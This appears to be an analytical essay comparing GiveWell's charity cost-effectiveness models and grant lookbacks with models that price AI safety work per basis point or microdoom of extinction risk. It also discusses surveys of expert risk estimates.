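| 5% of people in the DRC get nets from other sources | Clinics may supply 25–50% of children under three | −15% to −30% |
| Nets wear out as slowly as one older brand | Families may keep a net for only about 1.6 years | −20% |
| Resistance to the standard insecticide grows by 1 percentage point a year | It may grow by 4 points a year in western Africa | −10%, for standard nets |
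| Vitamin A works as well where children also get azithromycin, an antibiotic | The two programs may prevent some of the same deaths | −20% |
| Without payments, vaccination in northern Nigeria would rise by 1.5 points a year | It had been rising by 5 points a year in several states | −10% |

The 5% came from trials run about 30 years ago, when hardly anyone in the study areas could get a net elsewhere. The Congolese government had since asked the Global Fund for over 30 million nets to give out at vaccination and prenatal visits. GiveWell's malaria staff had grown more concerned about this after talking to people who run net programs. GiveWell had dropped the 5% assumption by its 2024 model for Nigeria.

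None of these effects is large alone, but they all lower the estimated cost-effectiveness, and errors in one program multiply. If the reviewers were right about both other sources and wear, nets in the DRC would be 32% to 44% less cost-effective than GiveWell had thought. GiveWell notes that a team told to look for problems may find mostly bad news, and some evidence did point the other way. In the Nigerian states where New Incentives works, United Nations estimates of child deaths were 35–40% higher than the figures GiveWell used. More worrying, the two sets of figures tended to differ on which states had the most deaths, so GiveWell might have been choosing the wrong states.

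The reviewers also thought the models' complexity had caused at least two errors. The main spreadsheet for nets had 225 lines. Another possible problem came up only after the review, when GiveWell heard an argument that the combined vitamin A trials show signs of publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results may never have been published.

GiveWell expected the review to redirect between $5 million and $40 million of the roughly $325 million it planned to grant in 2024.

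### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing what it calls lookbacks, which compare a grant's results with the forecast it was based on. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers the first two rows below, and its written webinar recap, *Looking Back to Give Better*, covers the rest.

| Grant | Forecast | GiveWell's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, vaccination in Nigeria, $17 million | 4,300 deaths averted; 11 times the benchmark | 7,900 deaths; 25 times |
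| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria, first $5.5 million | 2,200 deaths averted; 24 times the benchmark | 450 deaths; 2 to 11 times, depending on the state |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers, about $65 million | About half the people use them | About a sixth do |
| AMF, nets in the DRC, 2023 | Child deaths fall by about 25% | About 25%; value per dollar as forecast or slightly better |
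| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania, $13 million | More clinics stock the antibiotic amoxicillin | 90% do, up from 48%; value per dollar about as forecast |

For its later estimates, GiveWell can check what a program cost and how many people it reached, but it still has to calculate the deaths averted with a model rather than count them.

The grant money spent per death averted fell from about $4,000 to about $2,200 for New Incentives, but rose from $2,500 to about $12,200 for Helen Keller's vitamin A campaigns, which had initially looked more cost-effective. New Incentives improved mainly because its cost per child fell from about $38 to $20 as the program grew and the Nigerian currency lost value. Helen Keller did worse because new data showed that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and that more of them would have received supplements without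 the campaigns. GiveWell remains highly uncertain about its estimate of 450 deaths averted by Helen Keller because it still doesn't know how common the deficiency is.

GiveWell also had to correct its New Incentives lookback. On July 9, 2025, it reported that its full $120 million for the program would avert about 27,000 deaths. Twelve days later, it found a mistake in its cost per death and raised the figure to about 45,000. It also switched the comparison to the original $17 million, because some of the $120 million had not yet reached anyone and using the full amount was misleading. An outside reader had calculated an upper limit well below GiveWell's figure in *Sanity check*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. GiveWell replied that the post assumed too few enrolled children.

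Evidence Action, which runs the program, installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned, and its own surveys suggested that people were using them. Then another study in Kenya, which GiveWell had funded for a different purpose, found much less chlorine in people's water. The two sets of data covered slightly different villages, and some were collected during the pandemic, so these differences might have explained the gap. GiveWell and Evidence Action paid for an independent survey in Uganda and Malawi, which confirmed the problem. Faller said that the charity's surveyors had probably departed from the written rules when choosing households and reading the chlorine tests, and three or four modest biases of this sort multiplied into a large one.

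GiveWell at first revised its estimate only "somewhat downwards", but later decided not to renew its funding in Malawi and Uganda. The charity Evidence Action said in *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* that it would close the program in Malawi and keep 55% of it in Uganda. It had phased out more than half its dispensers in Kenya the year before.

**Nets in the DRC.** GiveWell considered giving AMF $50 million to $100 million in 2023 but made a smaller grant because, it said at the time, it did not know enough about matters such as the share of nets that reach households. The lookback, GiveWell's most thorough, drew on three sets of survey data and on interviews in five provinces about what had gone wrong, with people ranging from health officials to village mothers. Interviewees described fraud, favoritism and nets tied together to make rafts, but also said that people valued the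 nets highly. Staff used an AI coding tool, under supervision, to compare the deaths of children born before and after each campaign. They could have made this comparison years earlier with the same kind of data but had lacked the time.

The close match on child deaths is less reassuring than it looks. In the webinar, Cohen said that GiveWell had expected a fall of about 25% and found nearly that. The footnotes to GiveWell's largest grant compare a measured fall of 16%, which could be due to chance, with a prediction of at most 14%. The two comparisons may cover different groups of children, but GiveWell counted both as agreement even though the measured effect was more than 50% larger in the webinar's comparison. The estimates of value per dollar also matched, but GiveWell researcher Steven Brownstone said that many of the adjustments behind them had changed since 2023, including those for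 how fast nets wear out and for what would have happened without the grant.

**Pneumonia treatment in Tanzania.** This grant paid for advice to the government. The government already wanted to supply more amoxicillin, so GiveWell had to work out how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. It found that the supply of medicines the grant didn't cover, such as paracetamol, had also grown, but more slowly. Officials told a GiveWell researcher that the advisers had helped them forecast demand, which the government had been underestimating. This is reasonable evidence that the advice helped, but it doesn't show how much, so the finding that the grant performed about as forecast is the weakest of the five.

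### How large the errors are

Criticism based on desk research has usually changed GiveWell's estimates by 5 to 30 percent. GiveWell expected Romer and Romer Present's entry to change its figure for dispensers by 5 to 10 percent. Most of the problems that the internal critics measured changed estimates by 10 to 20 percent, and the correction for fading deworming benefits was 10 percent. New data has changed the estimates much more. Value per dollar more than doubled for New Incentives, and the number of people using the dispensers was a third of the forecast. Helen Keller's grant averted about a fifth as many deaths as GiveWell had predicted. New evidence on spillovers and deaths also helped to triple or quadruple the estimate for cash. Only the grants in the DRC and Tanzania had results close to their forecasts.

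The typical error in a GiveWell estimate is therefore, at a fair guess, a factor of two or three in either direction, and a factor of five is possible. This guess is based on a handful of grants that GiveWell did not choose at random. It picked the first two partly because they were large or important and the findings could inform upcoming decisions. The true errors may also be larger, because a lookback usually keeps the original estimate of how well the treatment works and updates only the other inputs.

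GiveWell's staff seem to have a realistic sense of how far off their estimates can be. Their 25th and 75th percentiles for nets in Uganda were about 0.4 and 1.5 times their best guess. If the five grants in the table had carried ranges of the same width, the results for New Incentives, the dispensers, and Helen Keller in most states would have fallen outside them. About half of results should fall outside a 50% range, so three in five is close to what we should expect. This supports the critics on one point, because publishing such ranges would have given donors fair warning, even if GiveWell had kept ranking programs by its best guesses.

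The large errors in these grants all came from costs, from how many people used the product, and from how many needed it or would have got it anyway, rather than from the randomized trials. Most of these can be measured once a program is running, which is how GiveWell found the errors. Until they are measured, a program that GiveWell puts at 15 times the benchmark could easily turn out to be at 6, right at the current bar, or above 35.

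## How AI safety models calculate value per dollar

AI safety models have few inputs that anyone can measure once a program is running, and few inputs altogether. The models below have between three and about ten each, far fewer than GiveWell's model for nets. Nearly all of them fill in the same formula, or part of it:

deaths averted per dollar = baseline risk × share removed × people at stake × counterfactual adjustment ÷ cost

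The baseline risk is the probability that AI causes human extinction if the work doesn't happen. The share removed is the fraction of that risk the work eliminates. The other terms have the same meanings as in GiveWell's models. Multiplying by a moral weight converts the result into units of value.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a $1 million grant funds a research project that removes 1/100,000 of a 5% baseline risk of extinction. The probability of extinction falls by one in two million, or half a microdoom (a microdoom is a one-in-a-million change). With eight billion people alive, that averts 4,000 deaths in expectation. If half of the work would have happened anyway, the grant averts 2,000 deaths at $500 each. If the project removed only one-millionth of the risk, the cost would be $5,000 per death averted, and the modeler could not determine from later observations which estimate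 was right.

Many modelers stop before they count people and report the cost of reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The invented grant reduces the risk by 0.0025 basis points for $1 million, or $400 million per basis point. This lets people compare projects without first agreeing on how many future lives matter, a number that can outweigh every other input. *What does good look like for longtermism?*, an earlier post about funding thresholds, puts the number of morally valuable beings between 8 billion and 5 × 10^55, so one basis point could be worth from 800,000 to 5 × 10^51 lives.

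The number of basis points a project takes off total risk depends on the other risks humanity faces, so the basis point is not a perfectly neutral unit. Suppose a project cuts the risk from AI from 1% to zero. If there are no other risks, total risk falls by 100 basis points. If other risks would end humanity with 99% probability anyway, total risk falls only from 99.01% to 99%, or one basis point.

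### Starting from the field or from one researcher

Some modelers estimate how much the whole AI safety field lowers the risk of catastrophe and divide by the number of people in it or the money it spends. Others start from one researcher or grant and multiply probabilities, such as the chance that a research agenda is sound, that this person's part of it matters, and that the work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

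The second method can be more specific about what a grant buys, but its results are hard to judge. For example, multiplying chances of 10%, 1% and 1% gives one in 100,000, and few people have any intuition for whether the answer should be one in a million instead. The effect of the whole field is easier to debate because it is larger.

Dividing the field's effect by its size gives only the average contribution. A field of 500 people would probably achieve well over half of what 1,000 would, since the most promising work tends to get done first. One early interactive tool, *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, estimated the probability that one person joining the field would avert a catastrophe. A commenter objected that the tool assumed the chance of survival rises linearly with the number of researchers. The tool also treated the size of the field when advanced AI arrives as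 independent of the number of extra researchers one recruit leads to by then. Both depend on how soon advanced AI arrives, and the commenter thought ignoring this link made the answer oddly high.

### Sempere's field-level model

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026), starts from the field. The charity evaluator SoGive commissioned the work some years ago, and Sempere published it on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026. His model has four inputs.

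| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk removed by the AI safety community so far | 0.01% | 2% |
| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 | 7 |

The first input combines the baseline risk and the share removed, so the model has no separate inputs for them. Multiplying the other three inputs gives the total cost, and dividing that by the number of basis points removed gives the cost per basis point. This ranges from about $315,000 if every input takes its most favorable value, with the community having spent $63 million to remove 200 basis points, to $10.5 billion if every input takes its least favorable value and the community has removed only one.

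Such extreme combinations are unlikely, so Sempere ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave prices from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a range in which the upper end is about 700 times the lower. By comparison, the cautious and generous versions of GiveWell's model for nets in Uganda differ by a factor of four.

The estimate's range is wide mostly because the first input spans a factor of 200 and the second spans a factor of 33. In 2022, the careers organization 80,000 Hours put the number of full-time workers in AI safety at 100 to 800. Sempere raised that range because the field had grown since, and because some relevant research goes by other names. SoGive added a note doubting all four inputs. It suspected that the community had removed more risk, with fewer people and much shorter careers, but at a higher cost per person. The first three of these changes would lower the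 cost per basis point.

### Why the average price misleads

The simulation gives very different prices depending on how one summarizes it.

| Summary of the simulation | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Average price | $93.8 billion |
| Median price | $26.7 million |
| Price implied by the average number of basis points per $1 million (0.136) | $7.4 million |

The average is about 3,500 times the median and nine times the price in the least favorable combination above. It can exceed that price because the random draws sometimes fall outside the stated ranges. When a draw for the risk removed is very close to zero, dividing by it gives an extremely high price. A few such draws account for nearly all of the average.

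The standard deviation of the price, $70 trillion, is 750 times the average. Positive numbers can vary that much relative to their average only if there are over half a million of them and a tiny fraction make up most of the total. The true average may be infinite. For probabilities, Sempere often uses a beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1. A beta distribution fitted to his range of 0.01% to 2% closely reproduces his other results, and it puts so much weight near zero that the average of one divided by the draw is infinite. If he used that distribution, the $93.8 billion average depends on the particular batch of draws, and a larger batch would tend to give a larger average.

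Averaging basis points per dollar, instead of dollars per basis point, keeps draws close to zero from dominating the result, because they add almost nothing to the average. Suppose a basis point is equally likely to cost $10 million or $10 billion. The average cost is about $5 billion, which makes the work look prohibitively expensive. But a donor who gives $10 million is equally likely to buy a whole basis point or a thousandth of one. The expected result is about half a basis point, at an effective cost of about $20 million per basis point.

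$7.4 million is therefore the relevant figure for a donor who wants the largest expected reduction in risk from a fixed budget. It has the opposite weakness, since it depends heavily on the draws in which a small community removed a lot of risk, and the expected reduction shrinks if those optimistic draws are wrong. The median, $26.7 million, is less sensitive to either extreme and is the same whichever way one divides.

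All three figures are averages over the community's past work, so they probably overstate what an additional dollar would achieve. Sempere partly answers this by pointing to MATS, a research training program whose selection and mentoring should make its scholars at least as useful as the average member of the field, but he doesn't measure whether it does.

### Three thresholds for funding

To tell donors which projects to fund, Sempere distinguishes two prices that people often confuse. One is the most a donor should pay before switching to global health. SoGive (2021) set a "Gold Standard" of £5,000 per life saved, which makes one basis point, or 800,000 lives, worth £4 billion. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point, apparently for the same kind of comparison.

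The other price is what the best available projects charge to reduce existential risk by one basis point. A donor who has already decided to work on existential risk should look for that price and ignore the first. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he would have been foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost under $500. He suspects that confusing the two prices has led people to overvalue AI safety projects.

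His thresholds use the second price.

| Threshold | How he derives it | Price per basis point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum willingness to pay | All the money for existential risk, spent to remove all of the risk | about $5.4 million | Fund anything cheaper with enthusiasm |
| Technical AI safety work | The field-level model | $26.7 million (median) | Fund anything cheaper |
| Maximum willingness to pay | The largest effort humanity could mount | about $3 billion | Reject anything dearer |

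For the first, he assumes that funders have $3 billion to $15 billion and that total extinction risk is 7% to 30%. With $6 billion and a risk of 12%, for example, funders could pay $5 million for each of the 1,200 basis points and eliminate the risk. This threshold rises when funders get richer or the world gets safer. The funding range rests on an old estimate that Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion, so it needs updating.

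For the third, he imagines a project that prevents an otherwise certain extinction by employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each. Values in the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $32 trillion for 10,000 basis points. He concedes that the limit on humanity's spending doesn't strictly bind a small donor, but he uses it to warn that a project this expensive could never solve the problem at scale.

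Technical AI safety work falls between the other two thresholds. It is over 100 times cheaper than the maximum, but at the median it yields only about a sixth of the basis points per dollar that the ambitious threshold requires. At the mean it yields about half, so how cost-effective the field looks again depends on which of the two is used.

### Counting microdooms per researcher

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum used three models, which it called "extremely naive and simple", to estimate how many microdooms one additional AI safety professional averts. It assumed that the risk from AI is above 20%.

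One model assumes diminishing returns. It takes the field to have 350 people and an ideal field to have 100,000, and it assumes that growing from nothing to the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The benefit rises with the logarithm of the field's size, so each doubling removes the same amount of risk. The next person contributes roughly 0.2 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000), or about 50 microdooms (the post reports 49).

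Another model assumes that 10% of the people produce 90% of the impact and that the current field of 350 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, while the median person averts 31. A few exceptional people raise the average so much that it exceeds even the 90th percentile, which is 269. The last model assumes that growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk linearly by another 10 percentage points, so each added person averts about 10 microdooms.

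The post's first two models agree closely on what the field has already achieved. On the logarithmic curve, 350 people have lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each, compared with 286 in the second model. The next person on the curve adds only 49 or 50, about a sixth of the average. A field-level model does not show this gap between average and marginal impact. If Sempere's community had about 1,700 members and followed a curve of the same shape, an extra person would add about a seventh of the average, and his median price would rise from $27 million to about $200 million per basis point.

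The microdoom post values averting one microdoom at $40 million by multiplying 8,000 lives by the $5,000 it takes GiveWell's charities to save one. This is Sempere's first kind of price, the amount a microdoom is worth to someone who would otherwise buy bednets. The post doesn't estimate the cost of averting a microdoom or make a counterfactual adjustment.

### A calculator for one career

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates how much a new graduate would have to give to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as an AI safety career. Hazem was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between working on AI safety and starting a business and donating the profits. He tried to choose conservative inputs so that the result would be a lower bound.

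| Step | Input |
|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk removed by each doubling of research | 5% |
| Research done in the career, as a part of the field's total | 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years |
| Counterfactual adjustment | × 0.3 |
| People at stake | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell | $4,000 |
| **Value of the career in GiveWell donations** | **$13.6 million** |

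The calculator assumes that a career ends when artificial general intelligence arrives, around 2033, so a student who graduates in 2029 works for 3.6 years. It also gives less weight to beginners' work. Because a study of Norwegian universities found that the less productive half of researchers did 15% of the work, the calculator counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of a year and each of the next two as 0.7. The student's 3.6 years therefore count as (2 × 0.3) + (1.6 × 0.7), or about 1.7 years.

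The 90 billion people include future generations. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion future people. Hazem then halves that number, because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, and adds the people alive today to get about 90 billion.

He also discounts the value of donating to bednets. If AI goes well, it might soon wipe out malaria anyway, so he counts 10% of a donation's value. If AI kills everyone, a child saved at age two gets two more years instead of 58, so he counts about 3% of the value. Weighting these cases by their probabilities (28.5% and 0.2%) and counting full value in the remaining 71.3% leaves 74%. Dividing $13.6 million by 0.74 gives $18.4 million, and spreading that over 3.6 years gives his headline figure of $5.1 million a year.

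In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group Hazem had cited for the 0.75%, pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%. The group's forecast of when general AI would arrive was also three years older than the post claimed. Hazem could not say where the 0.75% had come from and thought he had probably failed to check it while using an AI model to find sources. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. Using 25% instead would multiply the estimated value of the career by about 33.

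The published inputs also produce only about half the value he reports. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is a tiny fraction of a doubling, and applying that fraction to the table gives about $6.6 million. Giving the career an equal share of what the field achieves over about three doublings would explain most of the difference, but it would again count average work instead of marginal work.

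The result also depends heavily on the figure of 90 billion, and some readers will count only people now alive. Using eight billion cuts the result to about $450,000 a year, which is still more than most graduates could donate, even with a catastrophe risk far below Samotsvety's. But this result depends on the 5% per doubling, which Hazem chose after a commenter suggested 5% to 10%. He says nobody has measured it and it is the input he trusts least.

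### One life a year, or 25,000

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a short LessWrong post from April 2026, counts years of life instead of deaths. It gives two usable estimates. The author abandoned a third, in which people live until the heat death of the universe.

| Step | Low estimate | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
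| Chance that the field's work succeeds | 1% | 50% |
| Reduction in risk if it does | 1% | 5% |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of life saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million |
| Years of work needed | 20 | 5 |
| **Years of life saved per year of work** | **about 40** | **1 million** |

The estimates per researcher differ by a factor of 6,000. The chance and size of success account for a factor of 250, the years of life at stake for six, and the number of researchers for four. At 40 years per life, the low estimate is that a researcher saves one person per year of work, which the author notes is slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year to effective charities. The middle estimate is 25,000 people per year of work, equivalent to donating £62.5 million.

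The post leaves out the baseline risk and treats its reductions as percentage points of extinction risk, which overstates the result if the author meant a 5% cut in a smaller risk. It also has no counterfactual adjustment. A commenter asked whether most safety researchers work on preventing extinction rather than making products safer to sell. The author replied that readers who think only 200 of the roughly 2,000 researchers do worthwhile work should adjust the numbers.

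Converting all these estimates to microdooms per researcher takes the number of people at stake out of the comparison, so the remaining disagreement is over what the work achieves.

| Estimate | Microdooms averted per researcher |
|---|---|
| Life-year estimate, low | 0.01 |
| Career calculator, with a 0.75% risk | 0.04 |
| Career calculator, with a 25% risk | 1.3 |
| Field-level model, median | about 2 |
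| Life-year estimate, middle | 10 |
| 2023 estimate, straight line | 10 |
| 2023 estimate, diminishing returns | 49 |
| 2023 estimate, average person | 286 |

The figure for the field-level model assumes that each researcher costs about $500,000 over five years. Only the calculator includes a counterfactual adjustment, and without it the values in its two rows would be about three times higher. The rest of the spread, a factor of nearly 30,000 from top to bottom, comes almost entirely from guesses about how much risk there is and how much of it research removes.

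### When the work might do harm

Everything above assumes that AI safety work either helps or does nothing. To allow for harm, a modeler replaces the share removed with:

(chance of helping × share removed) − (chance of harming × share added)

After a reader raised the possibility of harm, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of research lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8% instead of 10%, so the possibility of harm reduces the value by only a fifth. But if the harm is three times as large as the benefit, a 25% chance of harm cancels the value.

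The reader, Michael Dickens, thinks that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. He would rather see a new researcher explain how to avoid repeating this harm than adjust an input to the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, went further in the comments on Hazem's post, arguing that a large effect is easy to get and that the whole difficulty is making it positive. He thinks even worthless research does harm, because it draws attention away from better work and gives people false hope.

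Sempere takes the danger seriously and notes that people from the online rationality community helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But his field-level model deliberately counts only positive effects, because he considers technical safety research relatively harmless. He suggests that donors could fund only work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, and that drawing attention to AI may do less damage now that everyone is already paying attention. Both points are reasonable, but they concern future grants, whereas his prices come from the community's past record, where the case for harm is strongest.

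GiveWell's corrections for harm are small, but in an AI safety model the correction can make a project's estimated value negative, in which case lowering its cost would not make it worth funding.

### What the models borrow from GiveWell

| GiveWell's practice | The AI safety version |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual adjustment for what other funders would have paid for | Replaceability discount for the person who would otherwise have taken the job |
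| Common unit, expressed as multiples of the benchmark | Basis points, microdooms, or equivalent donations to GiveWell |
| Funding bar, now 6 times the benchmark | A maximum price per basis point |
| GiveDirectly as the program to beat, until 2025 | MATS as the program to beat |

Of GiveWell's adjustments, the counterfactual one loses the most evidence when applied to AI safety. For its Nigerian nets, GiveWell could ask the funders who might have paid instead. Hazem keeps only 30% of the value, a much larger discount than GiveWell's for nets, but he describes the figure as a judgment call and doesn't know how anyone could measure it. His one piece of evidence is that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. He takes this to mean that newcomers are not fully replaceable. It could equally mean the opposite, that more and more people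 are waiting for each position.

The common unit is easier to apply to AI safety, but expressing a career's value as equivalent donations to GiveWell combines an estimate of the risk the career averts with GiveWell's estimate of the cost per life. When GiveWell's cost per life rises, the career looks more valuable even though it averts the same amount of risk.

GiveWell uses a single threshold, whereas Sempere uses three, ranging from $5.4 million to $3 billion. A donor can use the highest to reject hopeless projects early, but the verdict on projects between the extremes depends almost entirely on how they compare with MATS.

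Sempere first wanted to use the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that focuses heavily on AI, as the benchmark. He decided against it because extra money does much less good there as the fund grows, its results vary a lot from year to year, and it spends only about an hour on each grant. MATS seemed more robust and easier to expand. He warns that the parallel with GiveDirectly is loose, because work on existential risk is far more speculative than giving out cash.

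GiveDirectly could serve as a benchmark because it has randomized trials behind it and can absorb very large sums by sending the same payment to more households. MATS has no such trials, and it has to select and mentor each scholar, so a much larger program would have to find more mentors and probably accept weaker applicants. Sempere adds that if a new billionaire paid for all plausible technical safety research, MATS would no longer need other donors' money, and they would have to update or discard the threshold.

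Even GiveDirectly was too unstable to serve as a benchmark, and GiveWell replaced it with a fixed value per dollar after tripling its estimate of the value of cash transfers. An estimate for MATS could easily change by more than that, because the figures per researcher vary so widely. AI safety funders could also fix a price, such as $25 million per basis point, and judge MATS and everything else against it. This would keep old and new estimates comparable, but it wouldn't make them more accurate.

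## What AI safety models use where trials are missing

Modelers use surveys, experiments on AI models and their own judgment to link a researcher's training to a lower probability of extinction. The table compares this evidence with the evidence for bednets.

| Link | Bednets | Training AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cost records and expected prices | Program budget |
| Output | Surveys of how many people sleep under the nets | Counts of scholars, papers and jobs |
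| Effect of the output | Trials: 45% fewer malaria cases | Alumni surveys, experiments on AI models, judgment about what would have happened anyway |
| Final outcome | Trials: 17% lower child mortality | Expert opinion on the size of the risk, then a guess at the share removed |
| Value | Moral weights, from surveys and judgment | The same moral weights, plus a decision on whether future people count |

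The two causes have comparable evidence for cost and output, and both depend on soft evidence for the value of a life. They differ most in their evidence for the final outcome. GiveWell can check its assumption about malaria deaths against trials that counted child deaths, but an AI safety modeler who starts from the number of researchers trained has no such count of the final outcome.

Sempere explains that no such count is possible because a trial would need several copies of the world, some with the program and some without. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and a very successful program lowers it by one basis point, to 9.99%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 140 million worlds with the program and as many without it.

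Even this trial would not show how to divide the credit. If a law passes only because one group drafted it and another lobbied for it, removing either group would stop the law, so separate trials would credit each group with the whole effect. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit among the contributors and would give each group half. Sempere considers Shapley values even less feasible than trials here, but he recommends roughly approximating them by lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result needed.

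### Surveys of the baseline risk

Modelers have more published opinion on the baseline risk than on any other input. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

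AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard later answered a similar question, and 59 people at a 2026 summit on existential risk answered one about the period before 2100.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
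|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The audience and the attendees chose to come to their events, which probably explains much of the gap between them and the researchers. A modeler who takes the baseline risk from colleagues in AI safety will therefore tend to use a higher number than one who takes it from the wider field.

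The researchers also disagree widely. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of them gave an answer of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Their median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. A modeler who weights every researcher's opinion equally would use the mean, so the doubling matters less for this purpose than it seems to.

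With a response rate of 10%, the result could depend on who replied. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 round, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. The share of all researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would then be about 20%, compared with 40% of those who replied. The same correction would reduce the 51% in the newer survey to about 26%.

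At least one skeptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the survey's questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers critics and says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method. The sample may also be skewed in the opposite direction, because AI Impacts thinks it has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

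*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that wording can change the answers too. The researchers in the latest survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Those two events sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers about extinction, which is much further from anyone's experience, are unlikely to be more reliable.

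A modeler also has to check which outcomes each survey counts as a catastrophe. The AI Impacts question includes permanent disempowerment, so using 10% in a model that counts only extinction overstates the baseline risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, which is one eight-thousandth of the toll of extinction, or a $100 billion loss.

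The Forecasting Research Institute, which tests how well people predict, sets its threshold much higher. In late spring 2026, it asked for the probability that AI causes a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Ten percent is around 800 million people, still only a tenth of the number in the extinction models.

The institute questions AI experts, experienced forecasters and the general public, and later scores their predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents its monthly surveys of experts and the public. The experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. We will know in a few years which group was closer. That will be good evidence about who can predict the spread of AI, but much weaker evidence about whose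 estimate of the probability of extinction to believe.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer matched the researchers' median in the latest survey, and their answers varied far less than people's. This agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because the models were probably trained on texts that discuss these surveys.

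Despite these faults, the surveys limit how much the baseline risk can distort an estimate. Moving from the 2023 researchers' figure of 5% to the Harvard audience's 50% multiplies the estimated value of a grant by ten. But estimates of what one researcher achieves, measured in microdooms, differ by a factor of nearly 30,000. Most of that disagreement must come from the share of the risk that research removes, which these surveys did not ask about.

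### Substitutes for a measured effect

The simplest evidence about a training program is what its former participants do now. Over 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety, but the program is very selective, and many of them would probably have found such jobs without it. At an 80% rate, the program adds 20 people to the field per 100 scholars if 60 would have joined it anyway, but only five if 75 would have, which makes each added person four times as expensive.

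Sempere proposes estimating what would have happened without a fellowship by comparing the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. The two groups should be almost equally able and motivated, so the fellowship would account for most of any later difference between them. A program could also fill a few of its places by lottery over several years.

Suppose 80% of 50 barely accepted applicants end up working in AI safety, against 60% of 50 barely rejected ones. The fellowship seems to add 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38. Five years of such cohorts would narrow it to between 12 and 28. The comparison is also useful to donors because extra money would admit people near the bar. But some rejected applicants will join a similar program elsewhere, so the comparison would understate the fellowship's benefit over having no program at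 all.

Even with a perfect result, the donor would learn only how many researchers the fellowship adds. To estimate the effect on extinction risk, the donor would have to multiply that number by the microdooms each researcher averts, which would bring back the factor of 30,000.

**Trade-offs between outputs.** Another approach is to ask several people how much more valuable one project or paper is than another, and combine their answers into a single scale. This takes a lot of time, and a reader can't easily see why a project got its position on the scale. But it can reveal inconsistent opinions. Someone who values paper A at ten times paper B, and B at ten times C, should value A at 100 times C, but may find on reflection that 20 sounds right. The scale gives only relative values, so people who agree that a paper is worth three months of mentoring can still disagree completely about how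 much either does to prevent a catastrophe.

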